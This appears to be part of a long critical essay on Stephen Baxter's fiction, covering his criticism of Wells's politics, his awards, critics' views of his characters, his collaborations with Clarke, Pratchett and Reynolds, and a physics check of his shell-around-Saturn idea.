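Baxter is much harder on Wells's politics. In the 2016 podcast interview, he credited Wells with seeing what was wrong with Victorian and Edwardian England, including its filthy cities and its waste of women's abilities, but objected to his remedy. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), a self-appointed class of scientific minds runs the world on everyone else's behalf, decides who gets what education and sends people it considers defective to colonies. Baxter said that Wells had given up on democracy by then and could not see where scientific government was liable to lead, which in Baxter's view was to eugenics and the gas chambers.

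To support this he quoted George Orwell as telling Wells, "Nazi Germany is what you've been arguing for all your life." That is a loose paraphrase. In the closest sentence in *Wells, Hitler and the World State* (*Horizon*, August 1941), Orwell wrote that much of what Wells had "imagined and worked for is physically there in Nazi Germany". He meant the order, the planning, the state support for science, the steel and the aeroplanes, but added that all of it was "in the service of ideas appropriate to the Stone Age".

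Orwell's complaint, unlike Baxter's, was that Wells was too sane to understand Hitler. Because Wells equated science with common sense, he took the Nazis for a relic that would soon collapse, and in early 1941 he was still writing that German air power was largely spent. Orwell traced the energy of such movements to racial pride, leader-worship and love of war, though he thought Wells was probably right that a planned society controlled by scientists would prevail sooner or later. The essay therefore supports the view that science alone does not civilise people, but not the claim that rule by scientists produced the death camps. That claim is hasty anyway, since the Nazis used scientists without letting them govern.

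Baxter's main argument holds despite the misquotation. He said that nobody should be trusted with power, including scientists, and that voters have "got to be able to vote the guy out", whether he is the local mayor or the president of the world. A self-appointed ruling class may be very clever, but nobody outside it can correct its mistakes. Baxter had already put some of this argument into *The Time Ships*, where Wells appears as a lecturer on the Babble Machines and the Traveller flees 1938 after hearing what kind of society is to follow the war.

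He applies the same test to world government, which he favours in a gradual form. He said migration, climate change and shrinking resources call for action by the whole species, and he believed power was slowly moving towards international institutions. The difficulty, he said, is democratic legitimacy, "as Europe has shown". The interview appeared in July 2016, weeks after Britain voted to leave the European Union, and Baxter called the moment "a bump in the road".

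Wells changed his mind too, and Baxter thinks people should remember him for it. During the Second World War Wells campaigned for a declaration of human rights, which a committee under Lord Sankey revised and issued in 1940. Orwell dismissed the Sankey Declaration along with "the usual rigmarole about a World State". That was unfair, because John Humphrey, the United Nations official who prepared the first draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947, consulted Wells's text as one of his models. Humphrey had plenty of others, so Baxter is being generous when he calls Wells "very influential". But he is right that Wells moved from designing a government that could do as it liked with people for their own good to listing things that no government may do to them.

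### The awards

*The Time Ships* won more prizes than any of Baxter's other books. Sources disagree about the award dates because some use the year of publication and others the year of the ceremony. The Philip K. Dick Award causes the most confusion because it goes to books published in paperback in the United States, and Baxter's US paperbacks came out a year or more after the British hardbacks.

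| Work and first publication | Award | Year | What the year refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Time Ships* (1995) | BSFA Award, novel | 1995 | Publication |
| *The Time Ships* | John W. Campbell Memorial Award | 1996 | Ceremony |
| *The Time Ships* | Kurd Lasswitz Award (Germany) | 1996 | Ceremony |
| *The Time Ships* | Philip K. Dick Award | 1996 | US publication; ceremony in 1997 |
| *The Time Ships* | Seiun Award (Japan) | 1999 | Ceremony |
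| *Voyage* (1996) | Sidewise Award for alternate history | 1996 | Publication |
| *Vacuum Diagrams* (1997) | Philip K. Dick Award | 1999 | US publication; ceremony in 2000 |
| *Mayflower II* (2004) | BSFA Award, short fiction | 2005 | Ceremony |

Baxter has never won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, the best-known British prize for a science fiction novel. By early 2011, as Vector reported, the judges had shortlisted him seven times, for books from *Raft* to *The H-Bomb Girl* (2007). He was not on any of the shortlists from 2011 to 2025.

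According to Stephen Baxter's official website, he was President of the BSFA from 2008 to 2020. He was therefore in office when the association's journal devoted most of its Winter 2011 issue to him, but the essayists did not soften their criticism.

### Ideas and people

The usual complaint about Baxter is that his ideas leave too little room for his characters. John Clute, who wrote his entry in SF Encyclopedia, calls the hero of *Raft* "ineptly conceived" and finds "an occasional almost metallic flatness of tone" in *Anti-Ice* when the story focuses on individual people. He thinks the same flatness dulls *The Time Ships*, though he considers it the best single book of Baxter's early career. He does not think the science ruins the early novels as fiction, and he ranks Baxter as probably the leading living writer of scientific romance, the tradition of Wells and Olaf Stapledon.

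Jonathan McCalmont is blunter in *Vector*. He describes *Flux* as a "wheezing and bloated monstrosity" with "ill-conceived attempts at human drama". Yet he admires the opening of *Ring*, in which a girl called Lieserl grows up phenomenally fast. Lieserl makes a rival of another child and looks forward to seeing her the next day, but by then Lieserl has outgrown her. The two examples suggest that Baxter writes people well when the scientific idea directly affects a character's life, but badly when he adds a human story to an idea that doesn't need one.

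In the same issue, Gary K. Wolfe points out that the printed timeline of the Xeelee Sequence covers some twenty billion years and names only one person, the engineer Michael Poole, who is mainly there as a witness. Wolfe sees a turning point in *Coalescent* (2003), whose heroine Regina holds a family together through the collapse of Roman Britain. His best example is the short story "Last Contact" (2007). It takes place entirely in a garden, where a mother and her grown-up daughter talk about weeds and grandchildren while the expansion of the universe accelerates towards the day in October when it will tear the Earth apart. Wolfe thinks Baxter succeeds at this "only fitfully", and his example of failure is "No More Stories", where a twist reveals that a carefully drawn family was little more than a stage set.

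Adam Roberts treats the problem as one for science fiction as a whole. Readers need human-scale characters to care about, but a story that stays at that scale fails to convey how vast the cosmos is. Roberts argues that Baxter's many separate stories give glimpses of a whole too big for anyone to take in, and that this incompleteness produces the sense of awe. This is a good defence of the gaps between the stories, but a weaker one of a dull character within a story.

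Baxter went further in the 2016 interview than in his remark to Palmer about the universe as a character. He said that "the hero is really the idea", or that the universe may be a character that overwhelms everything else and leaves no room for the deep characterisation of mainstream novels. In the same answer he said that people underrate how good the best science fiction writers are at character, and named Clarke and Wells. The second remark weakens the first, because if Wells could combine large ideas with good characters, one need not exclude the other.

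*Evolution* (2002) best fits Baxter's reply. It follows one line of descent from Purga, a small primate living among the dinosaurs, to the remnants of humanity five hundred million years from now. It has nineteen episodes in about six hundred pages, so no character lasts much more than thirty pages. Niall Harrison, who defends the book in Vector, argues that the narrator's modern, documentary voice unifies it. He singles out the episode about Mother, a woman in North Africa 60,000 years ago who sees causes and connections that others miss. When her son dies of a wasting illness, she reasons that somebody must have willed it, picks a culprit and takes revenge. Soon she is finding intentions in rivers and the sun. Through her grief, Baxter presents a theory of how religion and war began. He deliberately keeps his distance from the characters, and Clute compares the book's view of people to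 that of a man watching creatures in a drop of water through a microscope. Clute calls *Evolution* perhaps the finest of the later stand-alone novels.

*Flood* (2008) is a harder test because it follows the same group of freed hostages for decades, from 2016 to 2052, when the sea closes over Mount Everest. Submerging the mountain would take more than three times the water in all the present oceans, and in the novel it comes from inside the Earth. Baxter told *Vector* that he began with the sequel, *Ark*, about young people stuck together on a starship, and invented the flood to give them something to flee. The idea then "dominated the book's development and structure". So by his own account, the critics are right about what drives the novel. Tony Keen, another of the *Vector* essayists, still thought it excellent, and it reached the BSFA shortlist.

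The same complaint applies to the novels since then. Clute describes *Galaxias* (2021), in which the Sun disappears for a day, as a long sequence of conversations and conferences heavy with explanation. *Creation Node* (2023) is set in 2255. Jack Deighton's review in *Archives » Stephen Baxter* introduces the novel through its rival powers: an Earth that controls the supply of nitrogen, a Moon that needs nitrogen to export helium-3, and the Conservers, who want to leave the solar system's resources alone and have sent a solar-sail ship to the Oort Cloud, the distant halo of comets. Clute finds the basic plot "dogged" but thinks the story darkens effectively as the factions mishandle a message from the heart of the Galaxy. He finds some lightness in the telling of *Fortress Sol* (2024), where humanity has good reason to hide from the rest of the universe. He discusses these two books without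 naming any characters, and he lists *Hearthspace* (2025) without comment.

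## Writing with Clarke, Pratchett and Reynolds

Baxter co-wrote ten of his fifty-four novels, four with Arthur C. Clarke, five with Terry Pratchett and one with Alastair Reynolds. In late 2010, when he had finished the Clarke books and barely begun the first Pratchett book, he told Vector that collaborating was "like a holiday from the inside of my own head". He had to work out how the other writer thought and how the prose worked, as he had when writing his sequel to Wells.

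### Clarke, by email and telephone

Clarke was forty years older than Baxter and one of the most famous science fiction writers alive, the author of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and an early champion of communications satellites. He endorsed *Raft* in 1991, calling Baxter a promising writer. Four years later he liked *The Time Ships*. He didn't provide a quote the publisher could use on the cover, but he sent Baxter a souvenir postcard of Wells, and they began to correspond.

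Baxter interviewed Clarke for magazines and then, as he told Palmer, thought of a follow-up to one of Clarke's early short stories. *Playboy* published it as "The Wire Continuum" in 1998. By then Clarke was in poor health and looking for collaborators on a novel.

Baxter and Clarke met only once. In the 2016 podcast interview, Baxter said this was in the early 1990s, at a Clarke Award event in Clarke's home town of Minehead, Somerset. In The Independent's *How We Met*, he says he first met Pratchett at a Clarke event in Minehead in 1992, so he probably met both men on the same occasion. Clarke was friendly but shy, and seemed to find email easier. He was in his eighties and living in Sri Lanka when they worked together, so he was often awake at three in the morning wanting to discuss something, and sometimes he telephoned.

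Di Filippo (2016), in *Paul Di Filippo reviews Stephen Baxter & Alastair Reynolds*, thinks that only Baxter will ever know how much of the writing Clarke did, but there is better evidence for their first novel, *The Light of Other Days* (2000). Broderick (2000), in *that new Clarke novel*, a message to an email list, guessed that the book was Baxter's with Clarke's name added, but then quoted a CNN interview that suggests Clarke did more. According to the interview, Clarke emailed Baxter a four-page outline, Baxter wrote the first version, and Clarke "played helper". Clarke had described the novel similarly in the 1999 edition of his *Profiles of the Future*, as one that Baxter "has now written from my synopsis". Clarke therefore planned the book and Baxter wrote most of the prose. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke, Arthur C* calls Baxter Clarke's principal "collaborator" of the new century, putting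 the word in quotation marks.

### A camera for any place and any time

The novel's central invention is the WormCam, which uses a wormhole, a tunnel between two points in space and time, as a peephole. General relativity allows for wormholes, but one wide enough to use would pinch shut unless something with negative energy, which physicists call exotic matter, held it open. Ansible's *The Light of Other Days* explains that the operator selects one of the countless natural wormholes that already link any two places, widens it and props it open with exotic matter. The inventors later learn to look into the past, because the far end of a wormhole can lie at another date as well as another place.

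Hiram Patterson, a ruthless media tycoon, owns the first WormCam. According to Publishers Weekly's account of *The Light of Other Days*, he starts by using wormholes for telecommunications, then brings in an estranged son, a physicist, who develops the camera. A reporter close to the family uses it to scoop the world's press. The government intervenes, other people discover the principle for themselves, and soon anybody can have a WormCam and nobody has any privacy. Some people wear "SmartShroud" clothing to stay anonymous in crowds, and a cult of dropouts stays permanently on the move.

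Looking into the past makes matters worse, because any curious stranger can now see everything a person did before putting on a disguise. Police reopen old cases, and historians have to discard most of their legends.

Ansible's review compares the book with earlier stories about time viewers. In "The Dead Past" (1956), Isaac Asimov saw that a machine for viewing the past can also show what happened a second ago, which makes it a perfect spying device. His story ends on a note of horror. Damon Knight's "I See You" (1976) imagined a society that such a machine had freed from guilt and shame. Clarke and Baxter mostly side with Knight, but their optimism depends on everyone having a WormCam. While only Patterson's company has one, it is a tool for blackmail. Once the public can watch its rulers too, corruption becomes very hard to hide.

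Ansible's reviewer had doubts about the human plot. One character's trial for industrial espionage works only because nobody makes proper use of WormCam evidence. The characters also spend much of their time announcing the next global development, a complaint critics also make about Baxter's solo novels. Even so, the reviewer thought the novel was probably the best of Clarke's collaborations and better than anything Clarke had written alone in at least ten years.

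### The Time Odyssey

*Time's Eye* (2004), *Sunstorm* (2005) and *Firstborn* (2007) rework the premise of *2001*. In Clarke's original, ancient aliens help intelligent life develop, but those in the new series, the Firstborn, destroy it because every civilisation uses energy and so slightly hastens the end of the universe. In *Time's Eye* they build a new world from pieces of the Earth taken from different periods, where United Nations peacekeepers from 2037 meet the armies of Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan.

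In *Sunstorm*, Bisesa Dutt, one of the peacekeepers, returns home to London on the day a solar flare knocks out the world's electronics. A physicist calculates that a far larger eruption will sterilise the Earth on 20 April 2042. The Firstborn arranged it two thousand years earlier by throwing a giant planet into the Sun. Most of the world's nations spend the next five years building a shield in space.

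A disc as wide as the Earth has an area of about 128 million square kilometres. Even if each square metre weighed only a gram, the disc would weigh nearly 130 million tonnes, about three hundred thousand times as much as the International Space Station.

Clarke and Baxter also gave the shield an artificial intelligence, Athena, that repeats lines spoken by HAL, the computer that kills most of the crew in *2001*. Athena is sincere when repeating HAL's sinister claim to be enthusiastic about the mission.

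Three reviewers of *Sunstorm* described a book about an engineering project, but they disagreed about whether that was enough to make a good novel. Kirkus Reviews (2005) found the characters "irritatingly clueless" and thought there was so much exposition that few readers would still care when the storm arrived. Publishers Weekly's review of *Sunstorm* compared the cuts between Mars, the Earth and the Moon to a film montage, but predicted that the size of the task would keep people reading. According to *Baxter, Stephen 1957–*, Jackie Cassada of *Library Journal* thought the book combined the best of disaster fiction and hard science fiction.

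*Firstborn* was meant to finish the series but ends on a cliffhanger, which led Publishers Weekly to call it "intriguing and frustrating." Clarke died in March 2008, and Baxter has not continued the series. Baxter says he took a habit of mind from Clarke, who preferred to talk about the next project, whatever an interviewer or a university wanted to celebrate.

### Pratchett and the Long Earth

Pratchett was famous for Discworld, a series of comic fantasies, but had started out in science fiction. In the early 1980s, just after he submitted the first Discworld novel, he had an idea about an endless series of parallel Earths. According to GamesRadar's *The Long Earth*, he wrote two short stories and part of a novel before setting the idea aside when Discworld became successful. He and Baxter often sat together at their publisher's dinners, where Pratchett would ask, "What news of the quantum?"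 At one of these dinners Pratchett described the old idea, and they talked until everyone else but the hostess had left.

That party must have taken place before 2011, the year given in The Independent's June 2012 article, because Baxter was already discussing the joint books with Vector in the autumn of 2010.

Pratchett told Jonathan Wright, in *Terry Pratchett And Stephen Baxter Interviewed*, that he had wanted a partner who could "use the word quantum with a straight face". Baxter came to Wiltshire for a weekend to agree an outline and brought a spreadsheet. He plans a novel with maps and timelines, whereas Pratchett liked to find the story by putting characters in a room and letting them talk.

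SFFWorld's *Stephen Baxter Interview* gives the fullest account of how Baxter and Pratchett drafted the story. They swapped ideas for about six months, wrote some sample pieces together, then divided the story into two strands and took one each. In December 2011 Baxter joined the strands, and he and Pratchett spent a week in Pratchett's study going through the printout. Pratchett had a rare form of Alzheimer's disease that affected his vision, so he used voice-recognition software and his assistant helped him with drafts. Both men admitted to three "hissy fits", one each and one shared. Baxter counted six pub lunches in one interview and about eight in the other.

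In the finished novel, people discover how to step sideways from our Earth into an apparently endless series of others. No other Earth has humans on it, so land and minerals are suddenly free. One prospector steps to another California, goes straight to the site of the 1848 gold strike and finds people there laughing at him, because they all have gold and it is worth very little.

Baxter wanted the worlds to change gradually. A traveller would reach the ice ages after crossing about a hundred of them, and dinosaurs further on. Pratchett wanted exceptions with no warning, such as a desert in the middle of the ice ages. One of his favourites was the "cue ball", a perfectly smooth world with breathable air and nothing on it.

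They asked the mathematician Ian Stewart, who had worked with Pratchett on *The Science of Discworld*. Stewart told them that the most fertile structures lie between order and chaos. In a very orderly system a small disturbance dies away, and in a chaotic one it overwhelms everything, but between the two it can grow into something new. Stewart's example was the modern fighter plane. Designers deliberately make it unstable, so it is always about to swing into a new orientation, and a computer keeps correcting it. When the pilot wants to turn fast, the instability produces much of the turn.

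This is only an analogy, but it suits the Long Earth. The cue ball surprises readers only because Baxter's gradual sequence has led them to expect something else. Baxter also wrote down every mad idea that he or Pratchett had and tried to fit as many as possible into the early books, in case they needed them for sequels, which he said paid off.

In the first book, Joshua, a young man, and Lobsang, an artificial intelligence, explore in an airship called the *Mark Twain*. Lobsang claims to be a Tibetan motorcycle repairman reincarnated in a computer, and has persuaded a court to recognise him as human. The joke raises a real difficulty, because no test of the machine could show whether the claim is true. A judge who accepts that people reincarnate has no obvious reason to rule out reincarnation in a computer.

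Abigail Nussbaum, reviewing the book for *Strange Horizons*, could hardly imagine two more different writers, and admitted she was tempted to work out who wrote what. Pratchett himself could not always tell, and would praise Baxter for a passage only to learn that he had written it himself, with some polishing. Private Percy, the First World War soldier who opens the novel, was Baxter's idea, but Pratchett had a friend research Percy's regiment and gave Percy music-hall songs to keep his spirits up.

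In 2012 The Escapist's *Sci Fi and Discworld Collide For The Long Earth* expected a trilogy, but the series grew to five books: *The Long Earth* (2012), *The Long War* (2013), *The Long Mars* (2014), *The Long Utopia* (2015) and *The Long Cosmos* (2016). Baxter told SFFWorld that he and Pratchett had finished drafts of all five by the end of 2013, knowing that their time was limited. Pratchett died in March 2015, and Baxter worked alone on the final volume's edits.

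### The Medusa Chronicles

Alastair Reynolds, a Welsh-born writer of space opera, was a fan of Baxter's before he was a colleague. Baxter says they met at Brian Aldiss's sixty-fifth birthday party, where Reynolds told him that he was the most inspiring writer "of the previous generation". Baxter remembers being 35 at the time, with a couple of books published. But Aldiss turned 65 in August 1990, when Baxter was 32 and *Raft* was still a year from publication, so the story has probably become embellished in the retelling. They used the remark in their novel, where a younger explorer says it to the hero in front of the cameras.

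That hero, Howard Falcon, comes from Clarke's novella "A Meeting with Medusa", which *Playboy* published in December 1971. Falcon explores the clouds of Jupiter in a balloon. Jupiter's air is mostly hydrogen, the lightest gas, so the balloon needs hotter hydrogen to float. He finds huge jellyfish-like creatures, the medusae, and barely escapes. At the end the reader learns that Falcon is half machine, rebuilt after an accident, and that he expects to stand between humans and machines in "the troubled centuries" to come.

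Reynolds had read the story as a boy, in an illustrated serial in the magazine *Speed & Power*. According to Stephen Baxter's official website, Reynolds suggested a sequel during a nostalgic email exchange. Baxter thinks it was a throwaway joke, but he reread the novella and within half an hour could see a novel in it. Clarke's estate gave permission.

Baxter and Reynolds met for half a day at the World Science Fiction Convention in London in 2014 and planned the book in six parts. They had meant to take the story to the stars but kept it in the solar system. Baxter wrote more of the early episodes and Reynolds more of the later ones. Baxter says that his own style is cool, like Clarke's, and that his characters feel deeply without acting on impulse. For example, when the machines take over the Earth, Falcon watches and reports it calmly. Reynolds's style is more physical, with "the quivering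 lips and the clenched fists". After drafting the episodes, they went through the whole text several times to smooth the joins.

Baxter could see no way to get from the real present to the crewed flight to Jupiter that Clarke had set in 2099, so he and Reynolds made the book an alternate history. An asteroid threatens the Earth in the 1960s, NASA uses its Moon rockets to deflect it, and governments pay for space flight from then on. Clarke had imagined large computers with personalities, like HAL, and had not foreseen a network of simple ones. The novel keeps his version, so its artificial intelligences are individuals with robot bodies who can make friends and bear grudges.

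People send these robots where humans can't easily work. Some throw ice inwards from the edge of the solar system, and others extract helium-3, a fuel for nuclear fusion, from Jupiter's atmosphere. Out of reach of their owners, they become self-aware and develop their own aims. Falcon mentors one of them, Adam. In Barnes & Noble's *Alastair Reynolds On Sentient Squids, AI, & Writing Like an SF Grandmaster*, Reynolds agrees that the two are like father and son.

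The law in this future counts whales, chimpanzees and even medusae as persons, but not machines, whereas a court recognised Lobsang as a person. Yet Baxter and Reynolds did not want the machines to be innocent victims. Adam grieves for other machines lost in an accident but has no sympathy for the medusae, whose organs the machines want to harvest. Reynolds said that both sides had to make mistakes, or Falcon would have joined one of them.

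Reynolds did not share the fear that drives his plot. In 2016, when asked about warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and others, he called them "a little over-blown". He thought a true thinking machine, with human-level intelligence and self-awareness, was many decades away, if not centuries. His estimate for intelligence already looks much too long. He wanted people to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change first.

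### A floor above Saturn

One of Baxter's own contributions to the book was the idea of enclosing Saturn in a shell that people could live on. It came from a simple fact about the planet. The gravity at distance *R* from the centre of a mass *M* is

*g* = *GM*/*R*².

At Saturn's equatorial cloud tops, *GM* is 3.79 × 10¹⁶ in metric units and *R* is 60,300 kilometres, which gives about 10.4 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth. Saturn has 95 times the Earth's mass, but it is so wide that its surface gravity is almost the same. A shell about 1,900 kilometres higher up would have the same gravity as the Earth's surface and 95 times its area.

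Baxter argued in 2016 that anything able to withstand one *g* could support itself there. He thought the shell might take "magic carbon nano-fiber tubing" but nothing impossible, and called it "relatively plausible" for such a structure.

The trouble is its size. Imagine the shell cut into two halves. If the material has density ρ and thickness *t*, each square metre weighs ρ*tg*, and the total force pressing the halves together is ρ*tg* × π*R*². That force acts on a rim of area 2π*Rt*, so the stress is

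σ = ρ*gR*/2.

The thickness cancels out, so a thicker shell is no safer. For steel, with a density of 7,800 kilograms per cubic metre, the stress is about 2.4 × 10¹² pascals. The strongest steels fail at a few billion pascals, roughly a thousand times less. A house withstands one *g* because it is ten metres high, but the stress in the shell would equal that at the base of a steel column 30,000 kilometres high.

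Carbon nanotubes do better than steel. They weigh about a sixth as much, which cuts the stress to 4 × 10¹¹ pascals, but the best of them have withstood only about 10¹¹, a quarter of what the shell needs. They are also strong against pulling, whereas the shell's weight would squeeze them, and a thin shell would buckle long before the material itself failed.

Baxter compared his shell with the ring in Larry Niven's *Ringworld* (1970), a ribbon around a star at about the Earth's distance from the Sun. The ring spins fast enough to press its inhabitants against the inner surface with the force of one *g*. The stress in a spinning hoop is ρ*gR*, without the factor of one half that applies to the shell, and *R* is 150 million kilometres. In steel the stress would be about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ pascals, nearly 5,000 times the figure for the shell around Saturn. Nanotubes would have to be some twenty thousand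 times stronger than they are to form a Ringworld. Baxter was right that his idea is far more plausible than Niven's, but no known material is strong enough for either structure to support itself.

Saturn's atmosphere could hold the shell up, though. At the level where *g* is 10.4, its pressure is about the same as at sea level on Earth, enough to support nearly ten tonnes per square metre. A closed shell of that weight would float on the gas beneath it, and the great sideways stress would disappear. Its inhabitants would only have to place their cities carefully, because the shell would sag under a heavy one.
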